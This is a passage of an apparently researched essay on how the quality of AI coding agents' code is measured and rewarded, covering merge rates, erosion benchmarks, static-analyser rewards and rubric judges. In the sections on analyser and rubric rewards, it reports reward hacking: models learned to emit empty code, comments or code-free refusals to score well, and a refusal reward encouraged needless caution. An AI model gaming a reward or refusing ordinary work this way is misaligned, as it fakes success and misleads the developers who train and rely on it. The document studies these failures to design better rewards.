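In real projects, agents can revise their work. In March 2026, Microsoft published ten months of figures on its developers' use of GitHub's Copilot coding agent on the .NET runtime, the software that runs programs written in C#. The developers merged 535 of the agent's pull requests and closed 253 without merging them, a merge rate of 67.9%. The rate was 87.1% for pull requests from Microsoft's staff and 79.7% for those from outside contributors.

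Developers had reached a decision on 788 of the agent's pull requests, and they merged only 158 of these, about 20%, with no commits after the first human comment. This is close to the raw 23% in METR's study, though the tasks were so different that the similarity may be a coincidence. People also added commits to 52% of the agent's merged pull requests, about five times the rate for human-written ones.

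Some of the early failures came mainly from the agent's setup rather than the model. At first the agent couldn't download the packages needed to build the project, so it submitted code it had never compiled, and developers merged 38.1% of its pull requests. After they fixed the setup and wrote instructions, they merged 69%.

Other studies also found lower merge rates for agents than for people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) covers pull requests written with Claude Code, and *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) covers changes meant to make programs faster. The largest study, *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026), covers 349,156 changes to files that configure servers and networks.

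| Pull requests | Merge rate for agents | Merge rate for people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Performance improvements | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Infrastructure, agent disclosed | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Infrastructure, agent visible only in the commits | 87.4% | 78.9% |

The agents' apparent advantage in the last row reflects where developers use them. Projects that received these agent pull requests merged 86.2% of human pull requests, while other projects merged 75.6%. Within the same project, maintainers merged these agent pull requests 4.0 percentage points less often than human ones. The gap was 10.4 points for disclosed agent pull requests.

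Lower merge rates needn't mean worse code. Barrak and colleagues also compared 2,645 pairs of agent and human changes from the same projects, looking for configuration patterns that can waste computing resources. The agents introduced them in 10.4% of cases and people in 10.3%. Merge rates also seem to depend on who submits the code. Projects merged 86.6% of Copilot's changes when a developer submitted them and 70.3% when Copilot did. Maintainers may distrust agents, or developers may discard the bad changes before submitting the rest.

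Maintainers reject many pull requests for reasons other than the quality of the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected agent pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason. In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent correctly made a requested change to how .NET reads search patterns. The developer closed the pull request after seeing, from the tests the agent had to change, that the old behaviour was deliberate.

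Not every merge reflects a human judgment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 58% of the agent pull requests that received a review had only AI reviewers. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak indicator of code quality afterward.

Another check is how often developers later revert a merged change. Microsoft's developers reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%) and 0.8% of the others. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, developers reverted 11.5% of human changes within 90 days, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for the agent Devin. The other three agents' rates did not differ significantly from the human rate. These results are reassuring about serious defects, but developers have little reason to revert a clumsy function that works.

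### Maintainers as a standard

Maintainers rejected 32% of human changes that their own projects had merged, perhaps partly because a project's standards change over time. Reviewers also differ in taste, and Ritter thinks many of the code quality objections in METR's study were matters of opinion.

The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable, and these ratings were more consistent with the original decisions. The human changes averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%. So the maintainers mostly recognised good code as nearly ready, but were less predictable about whether to demand a last correction. When METR counted any score of 80% or more as a success, the models' success rates were still much lower than their test pass rates, so strictness about small corrections doesn't explain the gap.

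A rating of this kind would probably be a better training reward than a yes or no, because it would distinguish a change that needs one new name from one that needs rewriting. Random disagreement between maintainers would do less harm than one maintainer's consistent personal preference, which a model can learn. The corrected gap between tests and maintainers was 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 43.1 for pytest, where one person did all the reviewing. Pytest may have suited the models less, or its reviewer may have been stricter about AI-style code.

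METR's design can't settle which, because only one maintainer reviewed each change. Even at scikit-learn, which had two reviewers, METR split the changes between them. Having two maintainers review the same changes would show how much of the 32% comes from disagreement between reviewers. Developers would need to know that before using such verdicts as a reward.

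## Does passing code stay workable when it is extended?

METR's maintainers judged each change once, but most programs keep changing for years. A shortcut that is harmless in the first version can make the fifth much harder to write. When AI agents repeatedly extend their own programs, the code usually becomes more repetitive and tangled. There is reasonable evidence that this makes later work more expensive, but weaker evidence that it makes later work fail.

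### Extending the same program again and again

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new requirement and the code it wrote before, without the conversation that produced that code. The agent never sees the tests. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose a structure and then build on it.

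One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Search by structure, using placeholders. For example, `print($X)` should find both `print(total)` and `print(name)`.
4. Add rules for selecting code, and fix matches automatically.
5. Search Go, Rust and Java files.

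An agent that keeps everything specific to a language in one place can add JavaScript with little effort, but one that scatters Python's details through the program faces a large rewrite at checkpoint 2 and another at checkpoint 5. One solution ended up with a 117-line function, `find_matches_in_file`, which had a branch for each kind of rule and more branches inside those.

A program fully passes a checkpoint only if it passes the new tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints.

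### Verbosity and erosion

Orlanski and colleagues measured the code in two ways at every checkpoint. Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both) / (all lines)

A set of 137 search patterns picks out the wasteful lines, which typically involve variables used only once or needless checks for empty lists. If a 100-line program has 30 wasteful lines and 20 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 40/100 = 0.40.

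Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions it makes. Each function then gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a small search tool has these four functions:

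| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_rules` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| `list_files` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| `print_match` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| `find_matches` | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |

Only `find_matches` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 96/144 ≈ 0.67.

Suppose a new feature needs three more decisions. If the agent adds them to `find_matches` in 17 new lines, the function's mass grows to 15 × 9 = 135 and erosion rises to 135/183 ≈ 0.74. If the agent instead writes a separate 16-line function of complexity 4, erosion falls to 96/160 = 0.60 (ignoring the line that calls it).

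The cut-off at 10 makes the measure a little crude. Splitting `find_matches` into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7 would reduce erosion to 0, even if the split made no sense to a reader.

### How the agents' code changed

None of the 15 models got all the way through any problem. GPT-5.5 fully passed the most checkpoints, at 14.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the core tests, which cover behaviour that the requirements state or show. It passed the core tests at 67.3% of checkpoints but fully passed only 9.7% of them.

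Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line program whose `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. The last version read seven options by hand, each with its own pair of nearly identical branches and no shared helper.

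Almost all the growth in verbosity came from code duplication, which grew by 96% over the course of a problem. The density of the other wasteful patterns grew by 0.3%.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories. On average, the agents' code scored 2.3 times as high as the repositories on verbosity (0.44 against 0.19) and twice as high on erosion (0.68 against 0.34). Popular and obscure repositories scored about the same.

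The verbosity gap may partly reflect how verbosity was measured, because the researchers based some of the search patterns on waste they had seen in agents' code. The erosion measure doesn't have this problem. But the agents were also writing new command-line tools and servers that gained a major feature at every step, while many of the human repositories were mature libraries. The steps in the human projects were commits (saved changes) sampled from their histories, so the difference in level is more convincing than the paper's finding that agents' erosion grows five times as fast per step.

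Good projects can also score badly. The machine-learning library transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Scikit-learn has very little redundant code, but its erosion is 0.41.

### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts to get better code. In the first, they told the agent to avoid habits such as unnecessary error handling, trivial wrapper functions and very large functions. In the second, they told it to plan first and tidy up at the end. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but it fully passed 18 checkpoints instead of 29. GPT-5.3 Codex also wrote cleaner code with this prompt and passed as many checkpoints as before.

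The prompts mostly improved the agents' initial code without slowing its decline. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the course of a problem when the model had the first prompt.

Such prompts don't always help. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tested them on benchmarks where the model answers in a single call. Asking for quality increased the number of problems a static analyser found in every model's code and barely changed the code's complexity.

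### Newer models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard has results for more recent models. These were some of the standings on 21 November 2026:

| Model | Effort setting | Checkpoints fully passed | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | $3.87 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | $1.33 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 14.8% | $0.91 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
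| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | $1.51 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | $0.99 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | $7.91 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | $4.17 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

GPT-6 Astra's 16.3% is the highest on the board, so long sequences of changes remain hard even for recent models.

Some of OpenAI's newer models write less redundant code than GPT-5.5 but concentrate more of the complexity in large functions. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both have lower verbosity than GPT-5.5 and much higher erosion. The effort setting explains part of the higher erosion, because GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both have lower erosion at higher effort. But even at extra high effort, GPT-6 Astra's erosion is above GPT-5.5's. GPT-6 Sol, also newer, scores worse than GPT-5.5 on both measures.

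The board's verbosity scores are not comparable with the paper's, because the set of search patterns has grown from 137 to 341. GPT-5.5's score may still come from the smaller set, since it matches its score in the paper. But the larger set would not explain why GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol score lower, because adding patterns can only increase the number of lines caught.

GPT-5.4 has the lowest erosion on the leaderboard, 0.28, from the run with a prompt that told it to avoid bad habits. Asking an older model for clean code therefore still had more effect on structure than any of the newer models' improvements.

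### Projects that adopted Cursor

In SlopCodeBench, agents work on their code alone, whereas in most real projects people can step in. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Most of the adoptions took place between August 2024 and March 2025.

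The comparison works by subtracting the general trend. Suppose complexity rose by 60% in the projects with Cursor and would have risen by 13% without it, judging by the other projects. The estimated effect of Cursor would then be 1.60/1.13 ≈ 1.42, or an increase of 42%. (These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the real one.)

After adopting Cursor, projects had 41.6% more complexity and 30.3% more warnings from a static analyser than they would otherwise have had, and both increases lasted. Developers added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months. The share of duplicated lines didn't change significantly.

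Much of the decline in quality came from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for the growth of each project, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. The extra code may still burden reviewers, who must read all of it.

The study also estimated how complexity affects later work. Its coefficient of −0.718 on a logarithmic scale implies that doubling a project's complexity cuts the number of lines developers add the next month by about 39% (1 − 2^−0.718 ≈ 0.39), although the paper gives 64.5%. By the same calculation, the 41.6% rise in complexity after adopting Cursor would cut new lines by about 22%, which is far too little to cancel the initial surge. He and colleagues think many developers probably became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

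This is some of the better evidence that complexity causes slower work, because the analysis uses earlier values to separate cause from effect. The result still depends on statistical assumptions, and adding fewer lines of code doesn't always mean getting less done.

### How long the problems last

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed individual problems instead of whole projects. They ran static analysers on the code before and after each of 302,600 commits that carried an AI tool's signature. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Together they introduced 484,366 problems, nearly nine in ten of which were code smells.

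The most common issue was broad exception handling, as in the earlier `get_price` example. In one case, Claude Code wrote a handler that silently ignored any failure to load a file. Developers fixed the handler within hours.

Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that developers usually remove a problem early or not at all, although the older commits also came from earlier models.

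AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added more bugs and security problems than they removed. Liu and colleagues didn't measure human commits, because many developers use AI without recording it. The 22.7% is therefore evidence that AI-written problems can last, but not that they last longer than human-written ones.

### Evidence in favour of AI-written code

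Some direct comparisons with human code favour the AI. Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, had GPT-4o solve programming exercises and contest problems, then ran the static analyser SonarQube on its answers and on human solutions. When GPT-4o had no examples to follow, the odds of SonarQube reporting a bug in its code were less than 1% of the odds for human code. On introductory problems, the odds of SonarQube reporting a code smell were 3.6 times as high for GPT-4o as for people, but on harder problems the difference was not significant.

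A bug here means a pattern that SonarQube flags as faulty, not a wrong answer. When Santa Molison and colleagues ran a sample of 15 programs from each group, all the human ones worked, compared with 8 of those GPT-4o wrote without examples. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on such problems produced the cleanest code overall, but only 7 of its 15 programs worked. Molison and colleagues did not extend any of the programs, and the human solutions came from puzzle-solving websites, where people have little reason to write maintainable code.

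Studies of real projects are more reassuring. *Not All Agents Are Equal* followed changes for 90 days after developers merged them, and found that code from each of five coding agents needed no more maintenance per line than code written by humans. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, but they reverted commits from another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. Bug fixes also followed AI-written commits less often than chance would predict.

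These results make it unlikely that AI agents are filling projects with serious defects. They are weaker evidence about how well the code is structured, since developers rarely revert clumsy code that works. Developers may also give agents the easier tasks.

### If machines do the maintaining

Perhaps none of this matters if AI agents take over maintenance. Programmers avoid duplication and huge functions largely because people forget things and lose their place. An agent can search for all eleven copies of a comparison and edit every one. Long functions may not be a problem for it either.

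This objection has some merit. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 465 pull requests by agents, using a score that its designers calibrated on human maintenance work. The score predicted how much text the AI reviewers had to process. But the paper warns that some patterns that slow people down might be harmless or even helpful to an agent that looks things up with tools.

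SlopCodeBench's data also give the objection some support. If erosion caused failures, agents with more eroded code should do worse at the next checkpoint. But the correlation between erosion and the next checkpoint's pass rate was −0.018, practically zero, and the correlation with its cost was a weak 0.167. The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Agents' code became more eroded as their pass rates fell, but the benchmark doesn't show that erosion caused the failures. Pass rates could also have fallen because later checkpoints require more and the programs are longer by then.

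A better test gives an agent the same task in a clean and a messy version of the same project. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) did this with six pairs of projects and 33 tasks. Cleaner code made no difference to whether the agent finished, but the agent used fewer resources. Since only the code differed, this is good evidence that messy code makes work less efficient for agents as well as people. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on success, and it did not test whether the savings add up over years of changes.

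*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compares how well an agent builds on another agent's code and on a person's, using pairs of changes in which the second depends on the first. Its findings suggest that agents' code creates maintenance work that grows as others reuse and extend the code, and that current metrics fail to capture this work. If so, agents that maintain code need it to be good too, but lowering a program's erosion or verbosity score won't necessarily make it easier for them to maintain.

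## Can automatic measures of code quality serve as a reward?

A static analyser reports problems in code without running it, and it can check thousands of short programs in under a minute. Developers have therefore tried adding its reports to rewards based on tests. Models trained this way write code with far fewer reported problems, and when the reward also depends on tests, most of these models write code that works at least as well as before. It is much less clear that their code is better in any other respect.

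### How a list of problems becomes a number

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, describe a training method called REAL. It puts each program the model writes through a detector and a set of tests, and the reward is

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × (share of tests passed)

The quality score is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. REAL averages the two scores, so α is 1/2. A program that can't run gets −1 instead.

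The security detector traces whether a user's input can reach somewhere dangerous, such as a database query, without passing through a safeguard. The maintainability detector is MyPy, which checks the types of values in Python. In one example, MyPy reports that a temperature converter doesn't declare its return type and does arithmetic on a value declared as text. Both warnings are fair, but they cover a small part of maintainability, and a 240-line function with correct type declarations would pass.

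An all-or-nothing score also gives no credit for fixing 29 problems out of 30. Ouyang and colleagues used a graded score instead. The analyser Pylint rates a program from 0 to 10, and the reward is that rating divided by 10 if the code parses.

### Adding the scores or gating them

If the task is to read some input and print a result, an empty Python file earns 0.5 under REAL's formula, even though it fails every test. The file runs without an error, so it avoids the −1 penalty. It scores 1 for quality because it has no flagged lines, and 0 on the tests, so its reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

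A gated reward grants the quality score only if the program passes its tests. The version in this table gives 0.5 for passing every test and another 0.5 for a clean report:

| Program | Tests passed | Flagged problems | Scores added | Quality gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Partly working | 6 of 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Working | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Working and clean | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

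Adding the scores gives the empty file the same reward as a working program with one flagged line, and a higher reward than an honest attempt that passes six tests. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. Seven partly work and receive a reward of 0.3 each, and one is an empty file, which receives 0.5. The average reward is 0.325, so training pushes the model towards the empty file with a strength of 0.175 and away from each honest attempt with a strength of 0.025.

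The gate removes this incentive, but all eight attempts now earn 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Multiplying the test score by a quality score would keep some of the signal. For example, if the reward is the share of tests passed, halved when the analyser flags anything, the empty file gets 0 and the partly working program gets 0.3.

Masud and colleagues recommend using test results as a gate or filter, and advise against weighted sums in which a proxy can make up for failed tests. But they found that fixed weighted sums are common. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small pilot, also uses one, adding a test score to a score from the security analyser Bandit. It gives partial credit to distinguish code that doesn't parse from code that runs but prints nothing.

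Adding the scores doesn't make collapse inevitable, because a program that works and is clean still earns the most. But a model can still end up writing many clean programs that fail. After training with REAL, the smallest model Yao and colleagues tested wrote programs with no MyPy problems on 95.6% of a set of programming exercises and passed all the tests on 30.6%. About two thirds of its programs were clean but failed at least one test, and each of those would have earned at least half the maximum reward.

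### Rewarding quality alone

In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded only the detector's verdict. The model learned to write empty code or comments. They later repeated the comparison on their own benchmarks, with these results on the exercises checked by MyPy:

| Model size (parameters) | Reward | Passes all tests | No MyPy problems | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
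| | Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| | Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| | REAL | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 billion | Before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| | Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| | REAL | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

The small model mostly stopped solving problems when rewarded only for quality. The larger one lost 2.5 percentage points on the tests, perhaps because it already wrote working programs and could get a clean report by adding type declarations. REAL did best on the combined measure at both model sizes, but the same detector was used to train and score the models.

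The same experiments provide some of the most direct evidence that training on tests alone can make code worse. On a set of database tasks, this training reduced the share of the larger model's programs with no detected security problem from 88.2% to 5.9%, while its test pass rate rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. The share also ended below 10% for both smaller models. Ordinary test inputs don't include an attack, so a program that pastes user input straight into a query can pass. This explains why the reward didn't prevent the decline, but not why the model moved towards unsafe code. The larger model's decline was small on the other benchmarks.

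Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, had the same problem with a different analyser, Amazon's CodeGuru, when training a model to write secure code and refuse requests for malicious code. The reward was 1 if CodeGuru found no issue of medium or higher severity and 0 otherwise. The model learned that a response with no code always counted as secure.

PurpCode addresses this by giving the full reward only if the answer contains code and the code is secure. A refusal without code gets 0.8, because some requests should be refused, and insecure code gets 0. Writing nothing no longer gets a perfect score, but the model still has an incentive to be cautious. If it writes secure code with probability p, its average reward for trying is p, so on these tasks refusing gets a higher average reward whenever p is below 0.8. PurpCode's training also includes ordinary programming problems with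 tests, and basic security questions on which a refusal gets 0. The finished model refused harmless requests less often than before.

In an apparent counterexample, Ouyang and colleagues trained DiffuCoder, a model that writes code by repeatedly filling in a masked draft, with the Pylint score as the only reward. It solved 67.1% of HumanEval, compared with 53.9% after training on tests. They attribute the gain to tests giving a weak signal on hard problems. But rewarding the model for producing any code, whatever its quality, brought it to 65.2%, so most of the gain may have little to do with what Pylint measures. A second model, Dream-Coder, gained much less on HumanEval and nothing on another benchmark.

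### What a fair comparison needs

Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, published between July 2021 and October 2026. Only 70 of them measured any aspect of quality other than the one they set out to improve. About three in ten of the reported improvements came with no information on whether the code still worked.

Many methods also use more computation than their baselines. A model might write a program, criticise it, revise it and check it again, which takes four calls, while the baseline uses one. Some of the benefit may come simply from more tries.

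Best-of-n sampling is a baseline that gives the model as many tries as a repair method. The model writes n separate programs, and a scorer picks one. Kadam's scorer discards programs that fail the example tests in the task, then keeps the one with the fewest problems according to three analysers, weighted by seriousness. Suppose 40% of a model's programs have no flagged problems, and all of them pass the tests. The best of four independent attempts is clean with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87. A repair method that uses four calls and gets 80% of programs clean would double the single-attempt rate but do worse than best-of-four sampling.

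Kadam tested ten techniques on four models with budgets of up to 16 calls. These are some of the results for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, using four calls except in the first row:

| Technique | Flagged maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Complexity per function | Model judge's score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Instruction to write good code | 24.7 | 8.9 | 4.03 |
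| Model criticises and revises its code | 24.6 | 9.2 | 4.21 |
| Separate reviewer | 23.1 | 8.8 | 4.16 |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Repair loop driven by analysers | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |
| Reinforcement learning, then best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |

The instruction, the self-criticism and the reviewer each beat a single attempt on all three measures. Best of four beat all of these methods on flagged issues and the judge's score.

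The improvement in the table comes from choosing among four attempts. Used alone in a single call, the instruction added 4.0 to 7.1 flagged issues per 1,000 lines. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer, so the number of issues per program rose even more.

### Fewer warnings, lower ratings

The repair loop sends the analysers' findings back to the model, asks for a revision, and keeps it if the program still passes the example tests and has fewer findings. On every model, the loop removed more than 60% of the flagged maintainability issues. But the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, scored the results 0.17 to 0.54 points below best of four on all four models, even though the loop's programs had far fewer findings. On three of the four models, it still scored them above a single attempt.

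A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also preferred best of four on three models. Two human raters also rated the loop's code slightly lower, but the difference was not significant. The human ratings are therefore no good evidence that the loop's code was worse than best of four's, or that halving the warnings had made it better.

Across the 440 programs Kadam rated by hand, those with fewer warnings tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of −0.81 between warnings and ratings. But the number of warnings can still be a poor target, because a model can remove a warning without fixing the problems that usually accompany it. In another study that Kadam cites, human reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had satisfied an analyser.

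The last row of the table is the most relevant to training. Kadam trained the two Gemma models with a strict gate that rewarded a program only if it passed its tests and had no flagged issues. Neither model collapsed into writing empty programs. The trained models' code had about a third fewer flagged issues than best-of-four sampling from the untrained models. The judge's score rose by 0.17 for one model, but neither its score for the other model nor the human ratings changed significantly.

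The 31B model also solved 7.7 percentage points fewer HumanEval+ problems than the original model when each had one attempt per problem. It showed no such loss on programming contests held after its training data ended. The original model had scored close to the maximum on HumanEval+, an old benchmark it may have seen in training, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the 31B model got worse at programming.

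### One win in 66

Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, choosing the most cited ones and recent ones with the largest reported gains. On what they were designed to improve, 51 had a better simple average than a single attempt. Only one, CodeChain, was significantly better on its main target than best-of-n with about four calls, and 22 were significantly worse. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two significant wins (66 × 0.025 ≈ 1.7).

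This is strong evidence against taking reported gains at face value. PurpCode was among the 66. The evidence against training is weaker, because a trained model usually makes one call per task and the baseline here made four. A model that matches the best of four attempts in a single call would be a real improvement, but it counts here as a tie. When Kadam used best of two as the baseline, three of the ten training methods had better averages on every target measure, but the differences could be due to chance.

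Security techniques again reduced warnings more often than they improved test results. Of 29 techniques, 23 triggered fewer warnings than best-of-n, but only six produced more code that both worked and was secure when tested.

Kadam is the review's only author and works at Cerby, the company that paid for it. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies and extracted the data, and it was also a judge and one of the models tested. Kadam checked its decisions, and a colleague who recoded a sample agreed with 79% of its entries on whether a technique had helped or harmed. The review didn't fully assess 687 reports because their text wasn't available. The human raters were Kadam and a colleague, though they didn't know which technique had produced each program. These problems affect the review's counts more than the experiments, which used fixed benchmarks and repeated every run three times. The experiments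 mostly cover short Python programs, so they provide little evidence about how code holds up in a large project.

### What an analyser can and can't judge

A developer can use an analyser to set a minimum standard, for example by withholding the reward from any program that pastes user input into a database query, however good it is otherwise. Analysers can also rank programs that already pass their tests, as in best-of-n. Both uses depend on which analyser the developer chooses. Kadam notes that on the same AI-written code, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of programs and another analyser, CodeQL, flagged 9% to 17%. Training with one analyser and evaluating with another is therefore wise.

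Above that floor, a higher score is weaker evidence of quality. Analysers commonly flag the `except Exception` in the `get_price` function from the online shop. A model could satisfy them by writing `except (DatabaseError, TypeError)` and still return 0. Measures of structure such as erosion have similar loopholes.

Analysers are weakest at judging whether an abstraction fits the problem. A tool can report that the shop's `format_price` and `format_receipt_price` are almost identical, but the decision to merge them depends on whether prices and receipts will change together, which is a fact about the business. Keeping the two functions separate could be a mistake in one shop and good design in another, but a score computed from the code alone would be the same for both.

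## Can a model with a rubric judge quality well enough to train on?

Unlike a static analyser, a language model can read the shop's two price functions along with a note on what the shop plans to change, and judge whether to merge the functions. Developers use a rubric, a list of criteria that the model grades separately, to make such judgments more consistent. This works well enough to compare coding agents. There is much less evidence that it works as a training reward for readable code or clear proofs, and in other fields models have learned to raise their rubric scores while their answers got worse.

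### How a rubric becomes a number

In the simplest version, a model judge decides whether an output meets each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula for the score:

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, however many criteria there are. Some rubrics also have blocking criteria, and failing any one makes the score zero.

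Suppose the online shop wants its receipts to show other currencies, and three agents submit patches:

| Criterion | Weight | Patch A copies `format_price` | Patch B extends it | Patch C extends it but breaks refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts show the right currency | Blocking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All other prices look the same as before | Blocking | Yes | Yes | No |
| The patch reuses existing code | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
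| New tests cover receipts | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names and comments are clear | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 3/6 = 0.5 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | 0 |

Patch C meets all three weighted criteria, so it would score 1 if there were no blocking criteria. Blocking criteria act as a gate, like the tests in a gated analyser reward. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) instead uses a weighted sum, with 0.2 for format, 0.3 for tests and 0.5 for quality, so tidy code that fails every test can score 0.7.

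The score depends as much on the rubric's weights as on the judge's verdicts. If clear names were worth 3 points and reuse 1, patch A would score 5/6 and patch B 3/6, so training would favour patch A, which copies code instead of reusing it.

### FrontierCode

FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition released in June 2026, is a detailed example of a rubric for code quality. Cognition built it to evaluate models, not as a training reward, and keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn them in advance. The company sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own coding models, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure good code.

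Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and rubrics, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The rubrics cover six aspects of a patch:

| Aspect | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | It runs tests. For open-ended tasks, a model first adapts them to details such as the patch's function names |
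| No damage to existing features | It runs commands in the project, which must finish without an error |
| Clean build and formatting | It runs the project's build and style checks |
| Useful new tests | It runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail |
| Limited scope | It limits which files may change and by how much |
| Code quality | A model reads the patch and scores it against a written criterion, and the score must reach a threshold |

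The check on the agent's own tests catches tests that pass whatever the code does. If a test for the shop's new receipts only checks that a receipt contains a number, it also passes on the old code, so the agent fails the criterion. But some weak tests can still get through. A test that calls a new function will fail on the old code because the function isn't there, even if the test checks nothing useful.

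The scope limits can cover the number of changed lines, the net growth of the code and the number of files. A model reads the change to check finer limits, such as keeping an edit inside one function. Lu and colleagues prefer ordinary tests for anything a program can decide, and use model grading for qualities such as readability and design.

Cognition also looks for ways to cheat each rubric before using it. The task's author tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or hostile programmer might, and Devin looks for further tricks. To find rubrics that are too rigid, the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one. The author then writes four more solutions that should get different scores between 0 and 100%, to check that the rubric can tell them apart. A Cognition researcher reviews every task.

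Cognition reports that this work reduced errors by 81%, but it's not clear which errors. One passage gives the figure as the reduction in wrongly accepted solutions compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and another as the reduction in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks.

### Two patches that print the same warning

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent must write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and sends it to standard error. It must then use the function for every warning in the project.

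Some warnings are several lines long. The rubric requires the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified example:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is unsafe.\n"
              << "Use it only on test files.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is unsafe.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only on test files.\n";
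```

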